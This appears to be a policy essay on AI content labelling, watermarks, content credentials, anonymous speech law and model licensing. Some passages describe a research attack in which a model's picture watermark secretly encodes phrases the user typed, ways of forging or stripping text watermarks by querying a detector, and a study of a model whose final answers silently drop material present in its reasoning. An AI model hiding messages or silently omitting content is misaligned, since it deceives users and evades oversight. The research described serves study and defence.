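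The music streaming service Deezer demotes material solely because of its origin. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the company reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. It labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. Deezer treats a protest song and a love song the same way, so this is provenance control, though it is severe for a musician who depends on recommendations to find listeners. Deezer has a reason other than taste, since up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

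The same policy would be harder to defend on a social network where residents argue about the harvest plan. Much of Deezer's concern is about fake listeners, but a leaflet that an elderly resident wrote with a chatbot may have only real readers. If one side of the dispute relies more on AI for writing or translation, demoting all AI text will reduce that side's share of the debate, even if the network doesn't know anyone's opinion. When a detector makes mistakes, some people will lose readers for leaflets they wrote themselves, often without learning why.

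### What readers do with a label

Recent experiments suggest that labelling an argument as AI-written has only a small effect on how persuasive it is. If labels made readers reject such arguments, even a bare notice would be a serious penalty.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a policy with a chatbot. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points when participants saw a notice that they were talking to an AI and the EU's label for AI-generated content. A statistical test ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction (0.15 standard deviations, a small effect). Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it correctly afterwards.

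Gallegos and colleagues found much the same for written messages in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to how much opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

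Labels can still make a text seem less accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people about a news article on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Those who saw an AI label rated the article as less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much as the others did. The accuracy finding conflicts with that of Gallegos and colleagues, possibly because people expect accuracy from a news article but mostly look for good reasons in an argument.

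For a legislator who hopes to stop misinformation, the experiments with true and false claims matter more. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises one in which labels on AI-generated pictures had three effects:

- people believed false claims with labelled pictures less;
- they also believed true claims with labelled pictures less;
- they became more willing to believe false claims with human-made pictures.

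FIRE had predicted the last of these, arguing that unlabelled fakes would gain credibility. Since platforms miss many deepfakes, some of that extra trust will go to fakes that should have had a label. The same summary covers a study in which labels that gave only a post's origin hardly changed people's intention to share or react to it, whereas labels that warned of harm did more to discourage people from sharing misinformation. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other studies in which engagement with labelled content fell, so the evidence on sharing is mixed.

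Notices that cover more than origin tend to change behaviour most. In the chatbot experiment, disclosing that the system was intended to persuade people weakened its influence. But someone has to read texts to decide which are meant to persuade or which are harmful. A government that finds its AI labels ineffective may be tempted to replace them with warnings of this kind, and would then move from provenance control to content control.

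These studies measured what people thought or intended soon after seeing one label. They cannot show what happens when most of what people read has been labelled for years, or how people respond when employers, advertisers and officials can see the label too.

### Russia's "foreign agent" labels

Russia has attached heavy consequences to a label about origin. A 2012 law required organisations that received foreign money and engaged in "political activity" to register as foreign agents and say so on what they published. The government later extended the status to media outlets and then individuals. Since 2022 it has been able to apply the status to anyone it considers under foreign influence, even if they receive no foreign money.

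From the beginning, the law labelled groups partly because of their speech, since a group that stayed out of politics could keep its foreign grants and avoid the label. The term "political activity" was broad enough to include the work of environmental campaigners. Supporters described the law as a transparency measure, though, and readers may well want to know who pays for a report.

From 2020, media outlets with this status had to label their material with a 24-word notice in letters twice the size of their text. The news site Meduza lost most of its advertisers soon after it received the status in April 2021. Another outlet, VTimes, closed within weeks of its designation. Courts fined outlets that left out the notice, and the state gradually barred people with the status from activities such as teaching children and standing for election.

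The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on the system in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), a case brought by 73 organisations. It found that the law's key terms were too vague for anyone to predict who would fall under it, that the authorities had not justified the label, and that the penalties were disproportionate. In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), which had 107 applicants, the court went further, finding that the label was stigmatising and misleading and that the law's purpose was to punish and intimidate people rather than to inform the public. Russia had left the Convention by then, but the court could still rule on what Russia had done before leaving.

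Unlike the Russian label, an AI label describes one text or picture and usually does not apply to the author's other work. "AI wrote this" is also less of an insult than a term that many Russians associate with spying. In the American case about Canadian films, the majority thought that audiences could cope with the term "political propaganda". The Russian outlets' experience is a strong argument against assuming this, although advertisers and officials did much of the damage, and readers may have been less easily frightened.

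The Russian case is most useful as a warning that once officials have a list of labelled speakers, a legislature can add each new penalty with only a short amendment. An AI law could develop in the same way if it required a register of accounts that had posted AI content. A later law could then bar those accounts from advertising or discussing elections without changing the wording on the label.

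### Should platforms ignore origin?

Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, argue that platforms should apply the same content rules to posts made by people and by machines. They reject a complete ban on synthetic content because platforms could not detect such content reliably enough to enforce it, and because a ban would remove much that has value. People use AI to express themselves, and audiences have an interest in hearing the results.

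They then reject special rules for synthetic posts. One of their examples is a fake recording of a politician discussing electoral fraud, released just before an election. It is harmful because it deceives voters about what the politician said, and a skilled impressionist could deceive them in the same way without a computer. A rule against deceptive impersonation covers both cases, while a rule about AI doesn't cover the impressionist and may prohibit an obvious joke. AI makes such harms much more common, but they argue that it does not create a new kind of harm, so platforms should improve and enforce their existing rules.

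Fisher and colleagues support labels because knowing the source of a claim helps people evaluate it. For example, readers would judge an essay disputing climate change differently if they knew an oil lobbyist wrote it. But they consider labelling a limited remedy, since dishonest users will avoid it and a labelled picture can still be abusive. Under their position, platforms can use provenance to inform readers but not to decide what to remove.

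The main reply is that scale changes the problem even if the kind of harm is the same. A moderator can examine one forged leaflet, but not a hundred thousand variations one person produced overnight. By the time moderators catch them under a general rule, the variations may have drowned out everyone else. Deezer's fraudulent streams are a real example, because nobody could make so many songs cheaply before.

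This is a good argument for acting on volume, which a platform can do without testing origin. It can limit how often any account posts, or look for hundreds of accounts that publish nearly the same text. These measures would also catch a campaign that paid people to copy leaflets by hand. Testing origin becomes useful where the fraud depends on automation and these measures alone fail, as Deezer can plausibly claim.

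Deception is the other reason for treating origin separately. People trust a video partly because they assume a camera recorded it, so a realistic synthetic video can mislead them even if its caption is accurate. This is a stronger reason to label realistic recordings than to label text, because readers don't treat a leaflet as proof of what it describes. Even for recordings, a rule need not single out AI. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks to society, suggests prominent labels for "generated or manipulated" images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that this wording applies regardless of technique, so it also covers older computer graphics and photo editing.

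A rule can ignore whether a person or an AI made the material and still threaten speech. India's removal duty treats a human cartoonist and an AI system alike, and it threatens satire far more than the accompanying labelling duty does. The quality of a general rule depends on its definition of harm and the procedure for applying it. Fisher and colleagues' proposal is attractive if the platform's rules are narrow and users can appeal, but much less so if a police inspector can declare a post unlawful and the platform has three hours to comply.

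Legislators have partly recognised this problem. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra) examined 409 laws, policies and proposals on online misinformation from around the world. Earlier measures relied heavily on broad bans on false information, while those since 2023 have increasingly addressed provenance, platforms' systems and remedies for victims. Provenance rules can spare officials from deciding what is true. But bans on falsehood remain among the most common measures, so a new labelling law will often be added to an older power to remove content, as happened in China and India. In such a country, a person who honestly labels a satirical video complies with the labelling law, but the video can still be removed under the older power.

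## Who can be identified and who can read the mark

An official who can remove a post can suppress that one text. If a mark on the post identifies its author, the official can also punish the author, which may deter other people from writing at all. Whether a mark identifies the author depends on what it records. It may show only that an AI system took part, or also which model it was, which account requested the text, or which person was using that account.

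Identifying an account may not identify the person using it, because colleagues share accounts, thieves steal them, and a provider may know a customer only by an email address. A state can link accounts to people by requiring identity documents at sign-up, without changing the mark.

| System | What it identifies | What would identify someone more closely |
|---|---|---|
| Visible "AI-generated" label | That an AI took part | Adding the model's name |
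| Claude's text watermark | Claude, but no user | A user number in the mark, or a separate key for each account |
| C2PA credential from a camera | The product that signed | A certificate that stays with one device, or an added name |
| China's hidden metadata | The provider and the item | Provider records that link the item's ID to an account |
| Watermark with a user number | The account | Sign-up records |
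| Identity statement in a credential | An online account, organisation or person | A check of government documents |

Suppose the farming council wants to know who used Claude to write a leaflet against the harvest plan. Anthropic says its text watermark contains no information about users, so the council could use a detector to trace the leaflet to the company but not to the user. The council could still ask the company to search its records for the leaflet's wording. Any provider that stores conversations can do this, whatever its watermark contains, so a user's privacy also depends on how long the provider keeps conversations and when it hands them over.

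### User numbers in a text watermark

A multi-bit watermark carries a message, which could be a user number. A message of *b* bits can distinguish 2^b accounts:

- 16 bits cover 65,536 accounts;
- 20 bits cover 1,048,576;
- 33 bits cover about 8.6 billion, more than the world's population.

Another 20 bits would be enough to record the minute of the year when the model wrote the text, since a year has 525,600 minutes.

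*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to embed such a message. Before each new token, the software uses the secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves, with a separate split for every bit. It favours one half if the bit is 1 and the other if it is 0. Each token falls into one half of every split, so the software favours tokens that match as many bits as possible. The decoder later recreates the splits and takes a majority vote for each bit.

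Until recently, a mark needed a lot of text to carry a long message. *WeaveMark* (2026) reports that the best earlier scheme it tested recovered the whole 32-bit message from only 17.1% of 200-token texts. Newer schemes do far better on unedited text.

| Scheme | Message | Length of text | Whole message recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveMark | 16 bits | 100 tokens | 92.8% |
| WeaveMark | 32 bits | 100 tokens | 48.0% |
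| WeaveMark | 32 bits | 200 tokens | 89.4% |
| PURA | 36 bits | 200 tokens | 91.7% |
| WeaveMark | 64 bits | 500 tokens | 89.3% |

In *PURA*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest using the message to record the user, the time and the model version. Two hundred tokens are roughly 150 English words, so a short leaflet has room for a number unique to its author's account.

Editing is a much bigger obstacle. Gloaguen and colleagues tested their scheme and several rivals on texts of 250 to 350 tokens, each carrying a 32-bit message. After they deleted or replaced 10% of the words, almost no message could be recovered in full. Their own scheme got 70.7% of the individual bits right after the deletions, but if the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 32 right would be about one in 65,000. After paraphrasing, bit accuracy was little better than chance. Guo and colleagues claim much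 better resistance to editing for PURA, which that test did not include.

A damaged message may also identify the wrong person. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that most earlier decoders produce a message from any text, including text with no watermark. If a provider has a million accounts and uses 20-bit numbers, about 95% of random results will match a real customer. With 32 bits, only about one in 4,300 will. To avoid accusing the wrong person, a provider therefore needs longer messages than it would need just to give each account a number, and longer messages require more text.

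A provider could also identify accounts with an ordinary yes-or-no watermark by giving each account its own key. To trace a leaflet, it would test the text against every key to find the one that matches. This would be slow with millions of accounts but easy if the council already had a list of twenty suspects. Readers couldn't tell from the text whether accounts had separate keys, so they would have to trust the provider's claim that all customers share one.

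A hidden message can record a user's opinions. *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) describes an attack on AI systems that both chat and make pictures. The researchers trained an open model, OmniGen2, so that a watermark in its pictures revealed whether the user had typed a set phrase, such as "I like antifa" or "I have depression". For the political phrase, their detector recognised at least 99.6% of the affected pictures at a 5% false positive rate. Nobody has shown that a commercial product does this, but an auditor who checks a mark only for a name or an account number could miss a serious violation of privacy.

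### Names in content credentials

C2PA's core standard no longer identifies people, so C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* directs software makers who want to name a person or organisation to a separate specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which was founded in early 2024. The recommendation says that news audiences often consider the identity behind a picture critically important.

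The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* describes two ways of adding an identity to a file. An organisation such as a newspaper can sign with its own certificate. An individual normally uses an intermediary, called an identity claims aggregator, which checks the person's identity with other services and issues a signed statement tied to that one file. The statement may be based on a government document, a website, membership of an organisation, a social media account or a cryptocurrency wallet.

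A photographer does not have to give a legal name, but a statement that lists several accounts can reveal more than any one of them. The guide's sample lists three accounts under the name "xyz" and a LinkedIn account under "J Smith". If a real photographer published such a statement, readers who knew only the pseudonym would learn the surname.

Adding an identity is optional in the specification, but software makers choose what their products do by default. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 review by the privacy research group World Privacy Forum, notes that C2PA's guidance calls for software to get a creator's consent before it starts collecting data, but that C2PA cannot enforce this on everyone who uses the open standard. The review also reports that some creators want their names permanently attached to their work to protect their rights, while others need to stay unidentified.

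In its own assessment of possible harms, C2PA (2024) accepts that government-issued certificates "may be used to enforce suppression of speech or to persecute journalists". The harms it lists include laws that force journalists to identify themselves and AI tools that put a user's sign-in details into credentials. Its safeguards include optional use, privacy guidance for software makers and lobbying for better laws. These may well prevent careless disclosure, but a government that wants to identify people can ignore all of them.

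### WITNESS's seven scenarios

WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, examined this danger in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. The report, launched in July 2026 after review by about thirty experts, describes seven fictional scenarios. WITNESS (2026) groups the causes of harm into misuse by regulators, capture of the system's architecture, and failures in how companies build their products.

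Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of the scenarios at length. In one, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that asks for her name and email address. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to stop this is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and when she sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, the file includes her name.

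In another scenario, a human rights organisation removes its staff's identities from footage of war crimes, but the credential still shows which software signed it. The organisation has published other videos under its own name with the same software, and few groups in the region use it. A hostile government can compare the footage with those videos and work out who was filming.

In a third story, from Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*, a person is refused a role verifying online material because the government considers their content ideologically unaligned.

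A government could order journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. WITNESS writes that this "would require no modification to the specifications whatsoever". The same software that lets a newspaper prove its identity voluntarily would enforce the order. A law can comply with C2PA's standard and still require people to identify themselves, so anyone judging a law that requires credentials has to read the law itself.

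These cases are invented, so they show what could happen but not how often it does. WITNESS also sees value in credentials. In its report *Trustworthy by Design*, lead author Jacobo Castellanos calls provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asks for safeguards while the system is still taking shape. The group often has to defend genuine footage of atrocities against claims that it is fake, and a reliable credential would help.

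### Signing without being identified

The simplest safeguard is redaction, though the record of a deletion usually shows what kind of information is missing. If an online store still holds an earlier version of the credential, someone could also use a watermark or fingerprint in the picture to find that version and read the deleted location.

Redaction also leaves the signature intact. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin explains that the authority that issued a certificate can always recognise it, and that anyone can link two pictures signed with the same certificate. He compares four remedies.

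| Method | Can the public link two pictures to one signer? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does it work with the current standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate the signer makes under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for every picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signatures that reveal only chosen facts | No | No | No |
| A mathematical proof that a hidden certificate is valid | No | No | Partly; existing checkers cannot read the result |

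Google uses a new certificate for each picture on its Pixel 10 phones. This protects a photographer from strangers who collect pictures, but not from a government that can compel the issuer to search its records.

The two stronger methods would allow a form of group signing. A photographer could prove that a picture came from someone accredited by a news agency without revealing who, even to the agency. Nobody could force the agency to name the photographer, because it would not know who it was. But it also couldn't identify a member who signed a fake. An agency might accept that risk for work in a war zone but not for routine reporting. Paquin has built prototypes of both methods, so the remaining work is mostly to agree on a standard and add support to checking software.

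Readers need protection as well as photographers. If a program contacts a remote server to check a picture, the server can record the reader's internet address, the time and the picture. WITNESS warns that such logs could show who is reading what across a whole country. Local verification avoids most of this risk because the program reads the credential inside the file, uses a trust list it downloaded earlier and sends nothing about the picture to anyone. It may miss a certificate that an authority withdrew that morning, but that seems acceptable for most readers. If a platform has stripped the credential from the file, however, the program has to search an online store, which can record the same details about the reader.

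### Who may use a detector

A reader can check a content credential with public software, but reading most text watermarks requires a secret key. Anthropic is testing its watermark detector in a private preview and plans to widen access. Eligible users include regulators, law enforcement, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies that EU law requires to check their own output.

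Under this order of access, the police in a dispute like the one over the harvest plan may be able to test a resident's leaflet when the resident cannot. If the police announce a positive result, the resident needs a journalist, researcher or civil society group to repeat the test. Media and civil society access is a valuable safeguard, but it works only if someone with access takes an interest in the case.

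The company that holds the key decides who may test a text and can see what they submit. It could also give a wrong answer that nobody else could detect, for instance by denying that its model wrote something embarrassing. Publishing the key would remove this power, but most text watermarks use the same key to insert and detect the mark, so anyone could then forge the company's watermark on text its model never produced.

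Some schemes use a public key that can detect a watermark but not insert one. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, point out that such schemes often need hundreds of tokens, which makes them less suitable for short texts. A company could instead keep the key secret and let anyone use its detector. Forgers could then try different wordings and keep those that raised the detector's score. Without knowing the key, Luan and colleagues used this method to build texts that fooled all three green-list detectors they tested. A writer could also use the detector to learn when they had edited a text enough to remove the mark.

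An open detector would still be fairer to people accused of using AI. A company can make abuse harder by limiting the number of checks and reporting a verdict instead of an exact score. These limits will not stop a patient attacker, but most residents who want to contest a result need only one check.

### Checking a text without revealing it

Luan and colleagues designed VOW to let an organisation check its own documents without showing them to the company that holds the key. Suppose the farmers' union wants to know whether a confidential report contains AI-written passages. The check has four steps.

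1. The union's software breaks the report into short sequences of tokens and scrambles each one.
2. The company applies its secret key to the scrambled sequences, which it cannot read.
3. It returns the results with a mathematical proof that it used the key to which it had publicly committed.
4. The union's software checks the proof, unscrambles the results and counts the green tokens itself.

The company learns roughly how long the report is but not what it says. It can refuse to answer, but a false answer would fail the check. The union can also keep the record and later show it to a court, which could repeat the calculation without the key.

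In tests, VOW detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones. As with other watermarks, paraphrasing weakened it badly. The design limits the company's power over results, but it also prevents the company from seeing whether a government is using the service to examine critics' leaflets. Luan and colleagues intended VOW for organisations auditing their own files, and wider use would require rules about access.

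### Counting AI texts without accusing anyone

Many public questions can be answered without judging any particular text. A school authority may want to know how many essays are AI-written, or a council may want to know how many of the letters it receives are. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) proposes a watermark for this purpose. It gives only weak evidence about each text but a useful estimate for a large collection.

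The idea comes from surveys on sensitive subjects. If some people give a random answer to a question about drug use, nobody can be sure what a particular "yes" means. But the researcher knows how often random answers occur and can subtract the expected number from the total.

Han and Hashimoto's software uses a secret key to sort whole responses into green and red. If the model writes a green response, the user receives it. If the response is red, the user receives it with probability e^(−ε), and otherwise the model tries again. A smaller ε makes the mark weaker and gives more privacy.

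With ε = 1, the software keeps about 37% of red responses. If half of all possible responses are green, about 73% of marked texts will be green, compared with 50% of unmarked texts. If 5% of the letters to the council are AI-written, the probability that the model wrote a given green letter is only about 7%, which is too low for an official to fairly treat as proof.

The total is much more informative. If 30% of 10,000 letters came from the model, about 5,690 would be green instead of 5,000. From that count, the council could estimate the AI share to within about four percentage points. Real text is less regular than this example. In Han and Hashimoto's main test at ε = 1, the average squared error was 0.0019, or a typical error of about 4.4 percentage points. With only 100 essays and ε = 2, the typical error was about 11 points.

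The privacy guarantee covers one text at a time. If the council had 50 letters from the same resident and 37 were green, it would have fairly strong evidence that the resident used the model, since chance would produce about 25. An authority that adopted this method should therefore count texts without keeping authors' names. The method would also be hard to reconcile with the EU's marking duty, which requires AI output to be detectable. But a legislature that needs only statistics could choose this method, and would then have no reason to demand a mark that exposes individuals.

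### Anonymous leaflets in American courts

In *Talley v. California* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that banned any handbill without the names and addresses of the people responsible for it. A court had fined Manuel Talley $10 under the ordinance for distributing handbills that urged a boycott of businesses selling the goods of employers who discriminated by race.

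The ordinance covered every handbill, though the city defended it as a way to find people responsible for fraud, false advertising and libel. The majority found that fear of reprisals could deter people from peaceful discussion of important matters, and noted that English governments had used similar rules to find their critics. Three justices dissented, partly because Talley had not shown that being named would harm him.

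*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) concerned a narrower rule. Ohio required a name and address on material meant to influence an election. Margaret McIntyre wrote leaflets opposing a school tax and signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school official who supported the tax complained, and the state's elections commission fined her $100. The Court ruled in her favour, seven to two. It reasoned that an unknown author's name adds little to what readers can learn from a leaflet, and that Ohio could punish deliberate lies directly without banning truthful anonymous leaflets.

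Her case resembles the imprint prosecution over Shelley's broadside, because in both an opponent could use a missing name against a political text. It also shows why a rule limited to elections can be more dangerous than it sounds, since political writing is more likely than most to make its author opponents. In a local tax dispute, they may include the officials who run her children's school.

Neither decision gives much help to someone challenging a mark that says only "AI", because such a mark leaves the author anonymous. The argument is much stronger if a law requires a user number in every text. Even if the number is invisible, the author has the same reason to fear reprisals if the government can decode it. American courts have not settled how far the two decisions protect people against hidden identifiers. The First Amendment restricts governments, so it would not stop a company from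 choosing to add user numbers.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, and in 2009 it extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Users could still appear under a pseudonym, so the rule worked much like a hidden user number, with the name available to investigators but not to other readers.

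The rule's effect on abuse was small. According to the Korea Communications Commission, malicious comments made up 13.9% of all comments in 2007 and 13.0% a year later. There was no control group, so other changes could have caused that fall or hidden a larger one. A 2012 study by Cho, Kim and Acquisti found a significant drop in abusive behaviour overall but no clear change within particular groups of users. The rule may have done some good, but much less than its supporters had hoped.

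The drawbacks were easier to see. Google switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube in 2009 to avoid collecting names. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld. Websites collect some of this information for their own reasons, but a law that makes them verify everyone increases the amount of personal data that can be stolen.

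The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen meaningfully, and noted that users had moved to foreign websites. It also found that the rule discouraged people from expressing opinions and put their personal data at risk. The court did not strike down a separate rule, which required identification for political comments on news websites during election campaigns, until 2021.

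Identifying a writer can lead to prosecution, as it did in the same period for a blogger who called himself Minerva and had become famous for gloomy economic forecasts. Prosecutors arrested him in January 2009 for spreading false information. A court acquitted him that April, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the offence. The real-name rule may not have been what exposed him, since investigators can also trace internet addresses. But he spent months in detention over an offence that should not have existed, and a more efficient system of identification would have made such arrests easier.

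### When accountability needs a name

People who want AI text to be traceable also want to help victims. A resident whose neighbour uses a chatbot to send hundreds of forged letters has no remedy if nobody can identify the sender. Guo and colleagues give the example of an employee who misuses a company's private model. If the watermark contains a user number, the company can identify that employee and clear the others. The account holders in this example work for the company, which can tell them about the watermark and usually already keeps records of their use.

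Justice Scalia, dissenting in McIntyre's case, argued that people are less likely to lie when they have to sign what they write. American law also lets the government require names where money could buy influence. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules for those who pay for certain election advertisements. Voters can learn something useful from a large donor's name, and a campaign that can afford television can bear the burden of disclosure more easily than a parent with a home computer.

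Putting a user number in every text marks millions of innocent texts to trace a few harmful ones, and careful fraudsters can remove it by paraphrasing. For serious crimes, investigators can often start with payments, internet addresses or a provider's existing records, so a government proposing a universal number should show how many cases those methods leave unsolved.

If a legislature still wants the number, it can reduce the danger by restricting who may link it to a person. A provider could hold the decoding key and reveal an account only when a judge orders it for a particular text and a specified offence. The law could require the provider to delete old records and to tell the account holder about the request once this no longer endangers the investigation. Where criticism is itself a crime, requiring a judge's order offers little protection because the judge may lawfully grant it,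 and the only way to rule out disclosure is never to create the record.

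## When permission to offer a model depends on what it says

A hidden user number helps an official find the author of an existing text. A model licence takes effect before any user has typed a prompt and covers everything the model might write. Under the farming council's approval rule, for example, the union might never learn that its chatbot could have written a critical paragraph.

An official who approves a model cannot read its future output, so they must judge it by a sample of answers, the training data or the company's promises. How far the licence restricts opinion depends mainly on which of four conditions the model must meet.

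| Condition | What the official checks | May an approved model criticise the harvest plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and registration | Who made the model and who owns the company | Yes |
| Ability to mark | Whether a detector finds the mark in sample output | Yes |
| Safety against specified harms | Whether the model gives real help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack | Yes |
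| Acceptable opinions | Whether the answers fit official values | Only if officials tolerate it |

The first two conditions are provenance control. The third is partly content control, because a tester has to read what the model writes about pathogens, but it does not favour a side in any public dispute. It also covers conduct that is hardly speech, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer network. Only the fourth is viewpoint control. A statute can combine all four in one application form, and the third can become viewpoint control if the statute leaves a word such as "harm" undefined.

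### China's filing system

China has the most developed licensing regime for public chatbots. In July 2023 the CAC, the internet regulator behind the country's labelling rules, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not research or a company's internal use. The final text was milder than the April draft, which had required all generated content to be true and accurate.

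Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party officially lists twelve, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom, but the list gives a developer little idea of what a chatbot may write. The article is more specific about what a service must not generate. It prohibits incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and content that damages the country's image or undermines national unity. It also prohibits terrorism, obscenity and ethnic hatred, which many other countries restrict too.

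Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes practically any popular chatbot. A company normally has to wait for the CAC to accept its filing before launching. Provincial officials examine the filing first and then pass it to the national office. By the end of 2024, the CAC had listed 302 services that had completed the process. An app that merely connects to an already filed model needs only a simpler registration.

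TC260-003, a technical standard of February 2024, turned the political requirement into a test for models. It lists 31 risks, of which eight concern core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The rest include risks to trade secrets and privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company tests its own model or hires someone to do so, and regulators can run further tests.

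| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every question mentioning China. Its questions must cover the political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects. The model therefore has to discuss these subjects, but in an acceptable way. Acceptable answers may influence opinion more than refusals would, because a user who receives a fluent answer has less reason to suspect that something is missing.

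Developers also have to aim above the stated pass marks to be confident of passing. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions on average has only a slightly better than even chance of refusing at least 285 in a sample of 300. For a 98% chance of passing, its average has to be about 97%. A cautious developer will aim higher still, since officials may choose different questions.

The standard also covers training data. Companies must check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. They may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and follows the same general approach. If a service produces prohibited content even after passing, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

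### Refusals and omissions in Chinese models

Researchers can observe some of the results by asking Chinese and foreign models the same questions. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu did this in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), using 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models each refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

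Models differ for reasons other than censorship, and a false answer about Liu could be an ordinary mistake by a model trained on little text about him. Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and foreign models narrowed on less sensitive questions, which a general difference in quality would not explain. They also found that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. This language gap was smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, so censored Chinese-language training data is probably not the whole explanation.

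A model can also suppress content without visibly refusing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Material about government accountability, transparency and civic mobilisation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, which sometimes contained language closer to state propaganda instead. A user who saw only the answer would see a text that looked complete, with no sign that anything had been removed.

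Neither study isolates the effect of the filing system. Chinese companies also face criminal laws on speech, informal instructions and the risk of offending officials, so they would probably restrict political answers even without an examination. Some of the tested models were downloadable versions, which may behave differently from the filed public services. Still, the evidence closely fits the standard's purpose, and the examination gives companies a concrete reason to train the restrictions into the model instead of waiting for complaints.

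As defenders of the regime can point out, it has not prevented Chinese companies from producing strong models, and its tests also address fraud, privacy and discrimination. These points would support testing for those harms separately, without the political questions.

A democratic government can claim the same power. In February 2024, Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law. On 1 March, the government advised platforms to obtain explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. After developers protested, it withdrew the permission requirement on 15 March and asked for warnings about unreliable output. The 1 March advisory came soon after a political answer and did not explain how much testing was enough, although "under-tested" sounds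 like a technical condition.

### Three American bills

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) described the same position as of August. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for the most advanced models, known as frontier models, but none is law.

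*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
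| Stage | Announced on 3 December | Revision of a July bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule on release | Approval required first | Government may block dangerous models | Commerce Secretary may block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the farming council's approval rule, because a model would stay off the market if the regulator did not respond. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) gives loss of control over AI agents and threats to public safety as reasons to act, neither of which concerns political answers. Schiff also praises the idea of independent monitors inside companies.

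The FRONTIER Act has changed since Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July. The House referred the introduced version to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold does not depend on the opinions in a model's output, and a resident's small home model would fall far below it whatever it wrote about the harvest plan.

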